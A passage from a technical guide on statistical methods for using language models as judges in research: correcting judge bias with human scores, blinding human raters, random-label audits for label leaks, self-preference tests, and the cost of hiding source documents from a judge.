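| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Llama 3.2 1B is a much worse annotator than GPT-4o, but it produced about the same share of false positives. Its extra errors mostly hid real effects or reversed them. Random labels produced few false positives because they are unrelated to the groups, so the models' errors probably differed between groups. Just over half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, and no one can hide that keyword from a judge that is labelling the text.

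These rates overstate the problem somewhat. Baumann and colleagues counted a result as a false positive if the human labels showed no significant difference, but some of those differences may be real and too small to reach significance with the human labels. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. The models are also old, and current ones may do better.

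High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 0.93 out of 1 on weighted F1, a standard measure of accuracy, and still led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. Trying several judges makes a false positive more likely. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Researchers should therefore choose the judge and prompt before seeing any results, or report the results from every combination they tried.

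### Correcting the judge with a few human scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human scores to estimate and remove a judge's error. A researcher has the judge score every answer and people score a random sample. The basic formula is:

corrected mean = mean judge score on the unlabelled answers + mean of (human score − judge score) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge in the caution study can see which training produced each answer. On answers that people haven't scored, its average is 6.6 for the new training and 6.0 for the ordinary one. People then score four answers from each group, which is far too few in practice but keeps the arithmetic short.

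| Group | Judge's scores | Human scores | Human minus judge | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training | 7, 6, 8, 5 | 6, 6, 7, 5 | −1, 0, −1, 0 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary training | 6, 5, 8, 5 | 7, 5, 7, 5 | +1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 |

The corrected means are 6.6 − 0.5 = 6.1 and 6.0 + 0 = 6.0, so the apparent effect of the training falls from 0.6 points to 0.1. The researcher has to correct each group separately, because if she pooled the eight answers, she would subtract 0.25 from both means and the difference would still be 0.6.

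The same method works for a regression slope. Suppose there are three amounts of training, coded −1, 0 and 1, with equal numbers of answers, and the judge's scores rise by 0.5 points per step. On the labelled answers, the human scores are on average 0.4 points above the judge's at the lowest amount, equal at the middle amount and 0.4 points below at the highest. The slope of that difference is −0.4, so:

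corrected slope = 0.5 + (−0.4) = 0.1

The correction works because the slope of the judge's scores plus the slope of the human-minus-judge difference equals, on average, the slope of the human scores. A correlation is zero exactly when the slope is zero, so testing whether the corrected slope is zero also tests whether the correlation is zero.

The correction is itself an estimate, and the confidence interval has to reflect that. For one group with N unlabelled and n labelled answers, the variance of the corrected mean is:

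(variance of judge scores) / N + (variance of human − judge) / n

The 95% interval for the effect of training runs from −0.4 to 0.6 with 1,000 unlabelled and 50 labelled answers in each group, and standard deviations of 2 for the judge's scores and 1.2 for the human-minus-judge differences. The judge's scores alone would give an interval from 0.42 to 0.78, which is much narrower but centred on the wrong value. Arawjo warns against subtracting the estimated bias and then treating the adjusted scores as human ones, because this shifts the interval without widening it.

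With 50 labels per group, a test for whether the judge's error differs between the groups would detect the half-point bias in this example only about 55% of the time. Arawjo therefore recommends always applying the correction, however good the agreement looks, rather than only when the test finds a difference.

A weak judge can make the basic formula's estimate less precise than an estimate from the human scores alone. If the judge's scores and the human scores have the same spread and there are many unlabelled answers, this happens when their correlation is below 0.5. A refinement called PPI++ gives a less informative judge less weight. With few labels, the weight is uncertain, so Arawjo's software, evalstats, adjusts it and widens the interval.

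In Arawjo's simulations with no real difference between groups, nine common tests gave average false positive rates of 15% to 17% on uncorrected scores and 4% to 5% on corrected ones. When Arawjo used real judges, deliberately assigning a different one to each group, the tests gave false positives 57% to 97% of the time without correction and 4% to 6% with it. For the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31, and a false finding appeared in 3.7% of the 300 random selections.

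### Choosing the answers and blinding the people who score them

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the unlabelled answers as on the labelled ones. The researcher therefore has to choose the labelled answers at random within each group. If people score only the suspicious or borderline answers, the correction will fit those answers and may be wrong for the rest. In Arawjo's simulations of non-random selection, most corrected tests still did fairly well on average, but one had a false positive rate of 59% in its worst scenario.

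If two models answer the same questions, people should score both answers to each question in the sample. The researcher also can't use the labelled answers to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then match human scores better on those answers than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most such correction methods for evaluating AI also assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

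Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per group, and evalstats reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. If a judge agrees with people on every answer in a small sample, the correction treats the judge as perfect. But a judge that matches people on all 30 labelled answers could still be wrong about nearly 10% of the others.

The people who score the answers also have to be blind to the condition. Let b be the judge's leak, as before, and h the leak in the human scores. If the training has no effect, the corrected slope is on average:

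b + (h − b) = h

The correction replaces the judge's bias with that of the human scorers. In clinical trials with rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. If the people scoring caution were equally biased, the corrected effect would be about 0.46 points too large on a scale with a standard deviation of 2. Readers would probably also trust the result more because people had checked it.

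These people should not see the judge's scores either. If seeing the judge's score moves each human score a quarter of the way towards it, the measured difference between the two is only three quarters of its real size, and a quarter of the judge's bias remains after the correction. A spreadsheet that shows them both the condition and the judge's score could therefore undo much of the correction.

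Removing those columns doesn't help if the text reveals the condition. In the story that accompanies the essay example, the raters are blind to the topic, but anyone who reads an essay can tell what it is about. Style can cause the same problem. In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated scores, new writing rules make a model's feedback shorter and better, but the judge gives higher scores to longer feedback. The judge agrees well with people (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), yet its scores show no benefit from the new rules (−0.08 points out of 25). The corrected estimate is 1.43 points, close to the true 1.5. The correction works here because the simulated human scores aren't biased toward length. If they were, that bias would remain in the corrected estimate.

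### How many human scores a judge saves

The value of a judge depends on ρ², the square of its correlation with human scores. With n human scores out of N answers in total, the corrected result is about as precise as one from this many human scores alone:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

For the essays, ρ² was 0.42, so 30 human scores per topic combined with the judge's scores were about as informative as 47 human scores alone. If two topics really differed by 0.3 standard deviations, an ordinary test would detect the difference about 21% of the time with 30 human scores per topic and about 31% of the time with 47. With human scores for every essay, about 215 per topic, it would detect the difference 87% of the time. The corrected p-value of 0.31 is therefore weak evidence that the topics are equal. The trained raters' scores for all 860 essays, which showed no significant difference, are better evidence.

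As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human score worth about one and a half. A judge with a ρ² below 0.2 is hardly worth using.

Dorner and colleagues found that, for pass/fail scores, ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the subject model's pass rate. Even with unlimited judge scores, the correction then saves at most half of the human labels. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge fails every wrong answer but also one in nine of the correct ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but half of the answers it fails are correct. ρ² is only 0.44, so with the correction each human label is as useful as about 1.8 labels without it.

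In their experiments, the saving was often less than half, and it exceeded half only when strong models judged much weaker ones. The experiments used models available in 2024, but the limit is mathematical and applies to newer models too. It doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than the subject model. Qualities such as caution have no obvious equivalent of a pass rate, so researchers studying them should measure ρ² directly.

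Baumann and colleagues found that two correction methods reduced false positives to the expected rate but increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arawjo, who found that correction detects more real effects than using the human scores alone. Baumann and colleagues were probably comparing corrected results with uncorrected ones, which detect more effects partly because they ignore uncertainty about the judge's errors.

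Replacing the judge's labels with human ones where they exist does not remove the need for correction. In the same study, this mix of labels gave false positive rates of 30% to 40%, while 100 human labels alone gave about 10%. If a false discovery would have serious consequences and human labels are affordable, it may be better to use only human labels.

### Other corrections

One of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested was design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues. It replaces each score with a corrected one and then runs an ordinary regression. In its simplest form, an unlabelled answer keeps the judge's score, and a labelled answer gets:

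judge score + (human score − judge score) / probability of being labelled

If people score a random 10% of the answers, and an answer gets a 7 from the judge and a 6 from a person, its corrected score is 7 − 1/0.1 = −3. This score makes no sense for a single answer, but the correction also accounts for about nine similar answers that nobody checked, and the errors cancel on average. People can score a larger share of the difficult answers, as long as the researcher knows each answer's chance of selection and none has a chance of zero. This avoids the problem with picking suspicious answers by hand, where the chances are unknown.

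*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) groups this method with prediction-powered inference, because both use human labels to correct the judge's average error directly. Another approach estimates how often the judge passes good and bad answers, then uses those rates to calculate the true pass rate. In the customer-support example, the judge passed 58.3% of the new model's replies. It passes 87% of that model's good replies and 5% of its bad ones, so this approach gives a true rate of (0.583 − 0.05)/(0.87 − 0.05), or 65%, which is correct. If we used the old model's 90% instead of 87%, the result would be 62.7%, and the new model would still look worse than the old one, at 63%. So this approach also needs human labels from both groups.

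Researchers at UK AISI instead put people and judges into the same regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score as:

β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × grader × model

For the caution study, the grader would be coded +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, and the model +1 for the new training and −1 for the ordinary training. β₁ then measures whether the judge gives higher scores than people overall, which does not bias the comparison between the models. β₃ measures whether that difference is larger for one model than the other, which can create a false positive.

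Suppose people find no difference between the models and the judge finds one of 0.6 points. If the scores are treated as ordinary numbers, β₂ and β₃ are both 0.15, and the difference according to people is 2(β₂ − β₃) = 0. A researcher who looked only at β₂ would report a difference of 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 points, because 2β₂ is the average of the people's difference and the judge's. If she left β₃ out of the regression and had far more scores from the judge than from people, her estimate would be close to 0.6.

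Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, and demonstrate it on simulated data. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the regression can help explain a bias. For example, if adding answer length to the regression accounts for most of the judge's preference for one model, the judge probably rewards length. But the results depend on choosing a suitable regression, and the human scorers still have to be blind to the condition. The regression also can't separate the effect of a model's name from that of its writing style if every answer in the data is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it.

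## Testing a judge by swapping and faking labels

A researcher can measure a leak without the human scores needed to correct a judge's errors. She keeps the text fixed, changes only the cue and has the judge grade it again. The crossed labels in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* and the mismatched keys for introspection reports both work this way. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses more conditions and also covers the judge's explanations.

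### Five ways to label the same pair of summaries

Five small open models compared pairs of summaries of 1,000 documents. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so one was rarely better than the other. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program that copies sentences from the document.

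| Condition | What the judge sees | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | How the judge chooses from the text alone |
| True | Each summary's assigned label | Against blind: the effect of adding labels |
| Inverted | The two labels swapped | Against true: the effect of which summary carries which label |
| Placebo | A credible badge with no information in it | Against blind: the effect of having any label at all |
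| Inverted, then corrected | Swapped labels, then the assigned ones after the verdict | Whether the judge revises its verdict |

The labels called "true" are not actually accurate here, because a language model wrote both texts. The next table shows how often each judge chose the first summary when it gave its verdict directly, and how often it changed its verdict after the correction.

| Judge | Blind | True | Inverted | Placebo | Changed after correction |
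|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |

Without labels, all five judges split roughly evenly. With true labels, they chose the summary labelled as written by a language model at least 75% of the time. The placebo badge had a similar effect on four of them and pushed Qwen2.5-7B the other way, so even a meaningless label can change a verdict.

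The inverted condition is harder to interpret, because the paper describes its counts in two incompatible ways. Its main measure assumes that swapped labels favour the second summary. On that reading, the judges mostly chose the same text after the swap, and having labels at all mattered far more than which summary carried which label. Elsewhere, the paper treats the same counts as a preference for the side the label indicates, which would mean that the judges followed the words "language model" from one text to the other. The second reading fits the revisions better, because Mistral-7B changed 76% of its verdicts after the correction, which would be odd if it chose the same text under both sets of labels. But a correction might also prompt a judge to revise simply by suggesting that its answer was wrong. Anyone repeating the test should record which text won, which label it carried and its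 position in the prompt.

The main measure is the fraction of all movement away from the blind verdicts that goes towards the summary the label favours. With true labels, Gemma-2-9B's choices moved 46 points, all towards the favoured summary, so its fraction is 1. A judge that changed two verdicts in a thousand, both towards the favoured summary, would also get 1. The size of the shift is therefore more informative, and Tapwal and colleagues report that too.

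They also gave judges two copies of the same summary with different labels. The judges called a tie 97.6% to 98.7% of the time, which they took as evidence that the judges have no built-in preference for either label. This is a weak check because a judge can easily recognise identical texts, leaving no close decision for the label to influence. It may still follow the label when two texts differ slightly, as nearly all texts in a real study do.

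### What happens to the explanation

To test whether labels change a judge's reasons, Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations it gave with and without labels for pairs on which its verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported an average between 0.75 and 0.81. That seems too large, because 0.5 on this scale already means the texts are unrelated, and both explanations concern the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines.

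A separate measure is whether each explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the side the label favours or to one of the other side. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the favoured side, compared with 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most 10% of the other judges'. The paper interprets the higher figures as a sign that those two judges fit their reasons to the label. But explanations unrelated to the label might be closer to the favoured side about half the time, so 43% is hard to interpret without the same figure for explanations written without seeing the label. The verdicts are much better evidence of a leak than the explanations are.

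### Writing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called "proof before preference". The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting passages that support them, but gives no verdict. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The total scores determine the ranking.

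They compared this with ordinary structured reasoning, in which the judge considers the same four criteria but nothing is locked. The table combines the results from all five judges, except where it gives a range across them.

| | Structured reasoning | Proof before preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ties, blind | 71% to 84% | 82% to 94% |
| Ties, true labels | 8% to 22% | 83% to 93% |
| First summary's share of other verdicts, blind | 61% | 51% |
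| First summary's share of other verdicts, true labels | 92% | 52% |
| Verdicts changed after correction | 76% to 82% | 5% to 22% |

Proof before preference removed nearly all of the labels' effect, even on verdicts that weren't ties. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts using proof before preference shifted towards the longer summary by at most 2 points, compared with 4 to 11 for direct verdicts and 9 to 14 for structured reasoning.

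The comparison may be unfair to structured reasoning, though. Its printed prompt names the four criteria but asks for the verdict first and a short explanation afterwards, so the judge may have chosen without reasoning first. It is also unclear whether the locked procedure can still find real differences, because a judge that called nearly everything a tie would look just as robust on these pairs. The judges did choose a language model's summary over a traditional program's at least 97% of the time, but the paper doesn't say which procedure they used. The paper also reports no confidence intervals, and all five judges are small and old.

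### Random labels in a correlation study

The caution study from earlier needs a version of this test that works on scores. The judge, shown which training each answer came from, gave the new model 6.6 on average and the ordinary model 6.0. The researcher takes 200 answers from each model and has the judge grade them again, but this time a coin flip decides whether each prompt says "caution training" or "ordinary training". Suppose these are the averages:

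| Actual training | Prompt says "ordinary" | Prompt says "caution" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Caution | 6.1 | 6.6 |

She codes ordinary training as 0 and caution training as 1, for both the shown and the actual value, and fits a regression:

grade = a + L × shown + T × actual + error

Here *a* is 6.0, L is 0.5 and T is 0.1. L is the leak in points, because the coin flip makes the shown value unrelated to anything in the answers. T is the difference the judge finds in the text. The original study had only the two cells where the shown and actual values match, which scored 6.0 and 6.6. No regression can separate L from T using those cells alone, so the researcher sees only their sum, 0.6.

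With 400 answers and a standard deviation of two points, the 95% intervals are about 0.1 to 0.9 for L and −0.3 to 0.5 for T. She can be fairly confident that there is a leak, but has no good evidence that the training works.

T may differ from the true effect. If the judge favours the new model's style, or detects the training from the wording, T includes that bias, and only a comparison with blinded human scores would reveal it.

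If the study has 100 different amounts of training instead of two groups, she shuffles the column of amounts before her script copies it into the prompts, then fits the same regression. Adding the product of the shown and actual values to the regression would test whether the leak is larger for some answers than for others. She can also include a group with no label to see whether labels raise or lower scores in general, which she can't tell from L alone. The rest of the prompt should stay exactly as it was in the study. She shouldn't tell the judge that some labels are false, because she would then be auditing a different prompt.

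*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested newer judges with random labels. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave 10,944 marks to human-written documents whose filenames attributed them to various sources. The analysis compared only marks that the same document received under different filenames. Labels typically shifted marks by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. On average, documents labelled as a language model's work lost marks, although Claude gave them higher marks.

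Even a small shift matters here because the marks covered a narrow range. They all lay between 2.5 and 6.8, and GPT-6.1 Sol's lay between 4.6 and 6.5. If a judge's marks had a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 0.15 points would be *d* = 0.3. An authorship study with 200 equally good, correctly labelled texts would then give a false positive a little more than half the time.

### Why shuffling the finished scores can't find a leak

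Shuffling the labels among the existing scores, without a second round of grading, is a permutation test. It tests whether the association between labels and scores could be due to chance, but not whether the labels influenced the judge. Testing for that influence requires the judge to grade the same outputs again with the labels changed.

In the opening example, the eight answers were equally cautious, but the words "caution training" added three points to each of the new model's scores. If the researcher shuffles the labels among the finished scores (6, 7, 7 and 8 against 3, 4, 4 and 5), she gets the same p-value of 0.03 as before and concludes that training and caution are related.

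Each score already includes whatever the label added when the judge saw it. Shuffling the labels after grading breaks the link between label and score whether that link came from the answer or the prompt, so a leak and a real effect look the same. If she swaps the labels before grading, the three points move with them. The new model's answers now get 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the ordinary model's get 6, 7, 7 and 8.

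### Audits that find bias where there is none

An audit of a judge can produce a false positive if it makes a poor comparison. For example, several studies of self-preference looked at questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly. They counted any support for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference. But a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and would then often pick a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

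Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing baseline by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the correct answer as the alternative. Self-preference is how much more probability the judge assigns to its own wrong answer than to the other model's. The table gives four of their results.

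| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points | 2,341 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points | 324 | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.7% | +9.4 points | 29 | 0.051 |

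Across 37,448 pairs of answers, only 51% of the earlier findings stayed significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That average includes reductions of more than 100%, where the judge supported its own wrong answer less than another model's, so it understates the remaining bias in judges that are still biased. The other 49% of findings were not all false. Qwen2.5-7B's 9.4-point result in mathematics, for example, just missed significance with only 29 questions.

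Another common method is difference-in-differences. An auditor calculates how much higher a judge scores its own family's models than other judges do, then subtracts the same figure for unrelated models. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses this method because it cancels the models' quality and the difficulty of each conversation. *GAUGE* (2026), which calls the measure scale-invariant, used it to compare a Claude judge with a GPT judge and found a self-preference of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

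The subtraction cancels a constant difference in strictness, but not a difference in how widely the judges spread their scores. Suppose neither judge favours any family, and the GPT judge gives Claude agents an average of 5 and other agents 4. The Claude judge ranks them the same way but spreads its scores more, giving 6 and 4. It scores Claude agents one point higher than the GPT judge does and the others the same, so the subtraction gives a false self-preference of one point.

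The top of the scale can have the same effect. If the Claude judge is two points more generous, it raises a 4 to a 6 but can raise a 6 only to a 7, the maximum. It then seems to favour its own family's agents by a point if they are the weaker ones, and to mark them down if they are the stronger ones.

Statisticians know this problem from policy research. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the method's assumption of linearity doesn't suit ordered categories. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, recommend models designed for limited outcomes. The calculation alone can't rule out that the 0.75 points in *GAUGE* are an artefact, though none of this shows that they are.

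*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who become attached to them, shows how much results can depend on how a judge uses the scale. One judge almost never gave a 0, so its average for the control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the main judge. This left less room for the treatment conversations to score higher. In one set of 24 planned tests, 22 were significant with the main judge. With the other judge, 12 were significant, and the effects for both Claude models became negative.

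Random labels avoid the false positives. If a judge ignores the label, its scores follow the same distribution under either label, even if it uses the scale unevenly. A leak can still go undetected at the ends of the scale, since an answer that already gets a 10 can't score any higher. Researchers should therefore include plenty of answers with middling scores. They can also use a Tobit regression, which treats a top score as "at least this high". *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a Tobit regression in a study where the treatment had pushed many more people's answers to the top of the scale, and the estimated effects grew.

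### How many answers an audit needs

A test at the 0.05 threshold has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this rule for its audit. If the judge grades each answer once, with a random label, the standard error of the leak is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of answers.

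Grading every answer under both labels, in separate calls, is far more efficient because each answer is compared with itself. The standard error is then σ√(2(1 − ρ))/√n, where ρ is the correlation between an answer's two grades. The table uses a σ of two points and a ρ of 0.8.

| Leak on a 10-point scale | *d* | Answers needed, one random label each | Answers needed, both labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
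| 1.2 points | 0.6 | 90 | 11 |
| 0.8 points | 0.4 | 200 | 22 |
| 0.4 points | 0.2 | 790 | 81 |
| 0.2 points | 0.1 | 3,140 | 316 |

Suppose a researcher audits 50 answers, giving each one random label, and finds no significant leak from label to score. If the true leak is 0.5 points, she had a 14% chance of detecting it. In a main study of 1,000 answers, that leak would produce a false positive about 98% of the time. Grading each of the 50 answers under both labels would have raised her chance of detecting it to nearly 80%.

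If her estimate is 0.2 points, the confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.3, so the leak could be far larger than most real effects of training. To argue that a leak is harmless, she should decide beforehand how large a leak she could tolerate and then show that the interval excludes anything larger. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) took this approach to demographic bias in models' ratings. It reported that its data bounded the bias at 0.084 points, just under the published figure of 0.090, rather than claiming that the bias was zero.

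The tolerable leak can be very small. In a study of 1,000 answers with a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of the difference between two equal groups is about 0.13 points. A leak of that size raises the false positive rate from 5% to 17%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 7,800 answers with one random label each, or about 780 graded under both labels. Either audit would need more calls to the judge than the study did, so removing the line from the prompt and grading everything again may cost less.

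When a judge repeats its verdicts almost exactly, by contrast, even a handful of changed verdicts can be statistically significant. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), 81 of 88 pairings of a judge with a bias test gave significant results, but only 43 exceeded the margin the paper had set for calling a judge biased, 5 verdicts in 100. Running many tests adds false alarms. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) looked for combinations of personal attributes that affect a model more than their separate effects would suggest. Methods that varied one attribute at a time flagged hundreds of combinations, and the paper's own stricter test confirmed about 3% of them.

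When an audit finds no problem, a researcher can test the audit by introducing the problem on purpose and running it again. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits benchmarks for questions that models saw in training, trained models on some of the questions and then ran the same audit on those models. For a judge, she could instruct it in its prompt to score answers labelled "caution training" slightly higher, then repeat the random-label test. If the regression still finds no effect of the label on the scores, its first result is only weak evidence that the judge ignores labels.

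## Hiding information from a judge without making it worse

If an audit finds that a label changes the scores, the obvious remedy is to delete it. Deleting "caution training" doesn't make the judge worse, because no rubric for caution refers to that label, but deleting a source document or an answer key can make it much worse. Even a judge that receives only the answer may infer from the text what the researcher removed.

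### What a judge loses without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had marked as supported or unsupported by a document. The researchers ran each judge with and without the document and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the document scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document it scored only about 0.01 higher.

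One of the paper's examples shows why a better judge doesn't help. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include one. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. With the passages in its prompt, the same judge pointed to one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

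The loss also affects correlations. Suppose one model makes unsupported claims 30% of the time and another 20%. If a judge flags a share h of the unsupported claims and a share f of the supported ones, the difference it reports is h − f times the real one. Balanced accuracy is (h + 1 − f)/2, so h − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. That is 0.17 for the best judge without the document and 0.55 for the worst judge with it. The real difference of 10 points therefore shrinks to 1.7 points without the document and 5.5 with it, and a researcher would need roughly ten times as many claims to detect the smaller difference. As long as h and f are the same for both models, the missing document only makes real differences harder to detect. But a judge without the document relies mostly on how plausible a claim sounds, so if one model writes more plausibly than the other, h and f will differ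 between them.

Hiding information from a judge can do even more harm when a model revises its work on the judge's advice. In one test, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After a revision guided by a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without a judge's advice, the answers met 87%.

When the researchers gave a judge the source for a different question, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Shuffling, though a good test for labels, is therefore a bad one for source material. With only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source, and made slightly more false complaints. A researcher whose source document names the model or the condition could therefore supply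 an excerpt instead.

The paper's theory predicted the detailed results poorly. The researchers wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81, of which 32 met the threshold they had set. Three results were significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted. When judges checked translations from English, those given the original sentence found 7 percentage points fewer errors in German and 11 fewer in Russian than those without it. Having a judge restate the source before grading a summary lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. The third reversal came from removing the question.

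### Reference answers and the judge's own knowledge

In the test by Guerra and colleagues, the answer key more than doubled the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. But the rubric's criterion also changed, from truthfulness to agreement with the key, so the key may not account for the whole improvement.

Whether a reference answer helps seems to depend on how many good answers a task has. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared references with source material on two tasks, and the table shows the same judge's balanced accuracy on each.

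| What the judge had besides the text | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor source | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries, so an accurate sentence can look unsupported if the reference leaves out the fact it states. With the article alone, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences, and adding the reference raised this to 70%. A reference could also bias a comparison between two models if one of them tends to pick the same facts as the reference's writer. On the questions, the reference helps partly because a correct answer simply repeats it, but the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%).

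Supplying a key doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the key might name someone who had never played football. The judges were supposed to grade only against the key, so they should have accepted any answer that matched it. On science questions with randomly swapped keys, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because judges rejected answers that matched the key. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong key was one the judge believed, which is good evidence that the judges were following their own knowledge.

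Newer judges did better in Lee and colleagues' tests, although the paper describes this as a general failure. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while its version with step-by-step reasoning lost 13.8. Prompting was less reliable. A firmer instruction to follow the key cut GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. When a real key contains a mistake, a judge that ignores the key may grade better.

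Withholding the answer key may not blind a judge, because a judge can identify the correct answer without it. In the study of whether a model hedges more when it is wrong, a judge without the key may therefore still score wrong answers differently from correct ones.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* predicted that a judge without the source would do worse without the question too. The judge's balanced accuracy instead rose from 0.645 to 0.790. It flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong with the question in its prompt, but only 20% without it. The paper suggests that the question may have led the judge to produce its own answer and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only a plausible explanation. The researcher could still try removing the question when measuring hedging, which a judge can often score from the wording alone. If removing the question changes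 the scores for wrong answers more than those for right ones, the judge's knowledge is probably affecting its scores.

Some information, such as other agents' remarks, may help explain an answer but may also sway the judge. In the statistical model that Guerra and colleagues fitted to questions about common misconceptions, seeing six correct peers multiplied Mistral-7B's odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9 and Gemma-2-9B's by about 0.7. Qwen2.5-7B barely reacted on those questions but gave higher ratings on two other benchmarks when it saw correct peers. A researcher therefore can't predict the direction of the bias for a new judge, or even for a familiar judge on a new task. Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer without the remarks first, then reporting whether the remarks change the rating.

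### Recognising the author from the text

The judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* favoured their own medical answers by 1.22 positions despite an instruction not to infer who wrote each answer. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions and showed no clear trend as the conversations grew from two turns to eight. More text should make an author easier to recognise, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence that recognition doesn't fully explain the bias.

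Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for judges to recognise which model wrote an answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and explained their choices, and each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The study focused on cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right. Judges that identified an answer as their own also tended to choose it, with a correlation of 0.63, but a judge might claim an answer as its own because it agrees with it.

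A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the correct answer over their own wrong one.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

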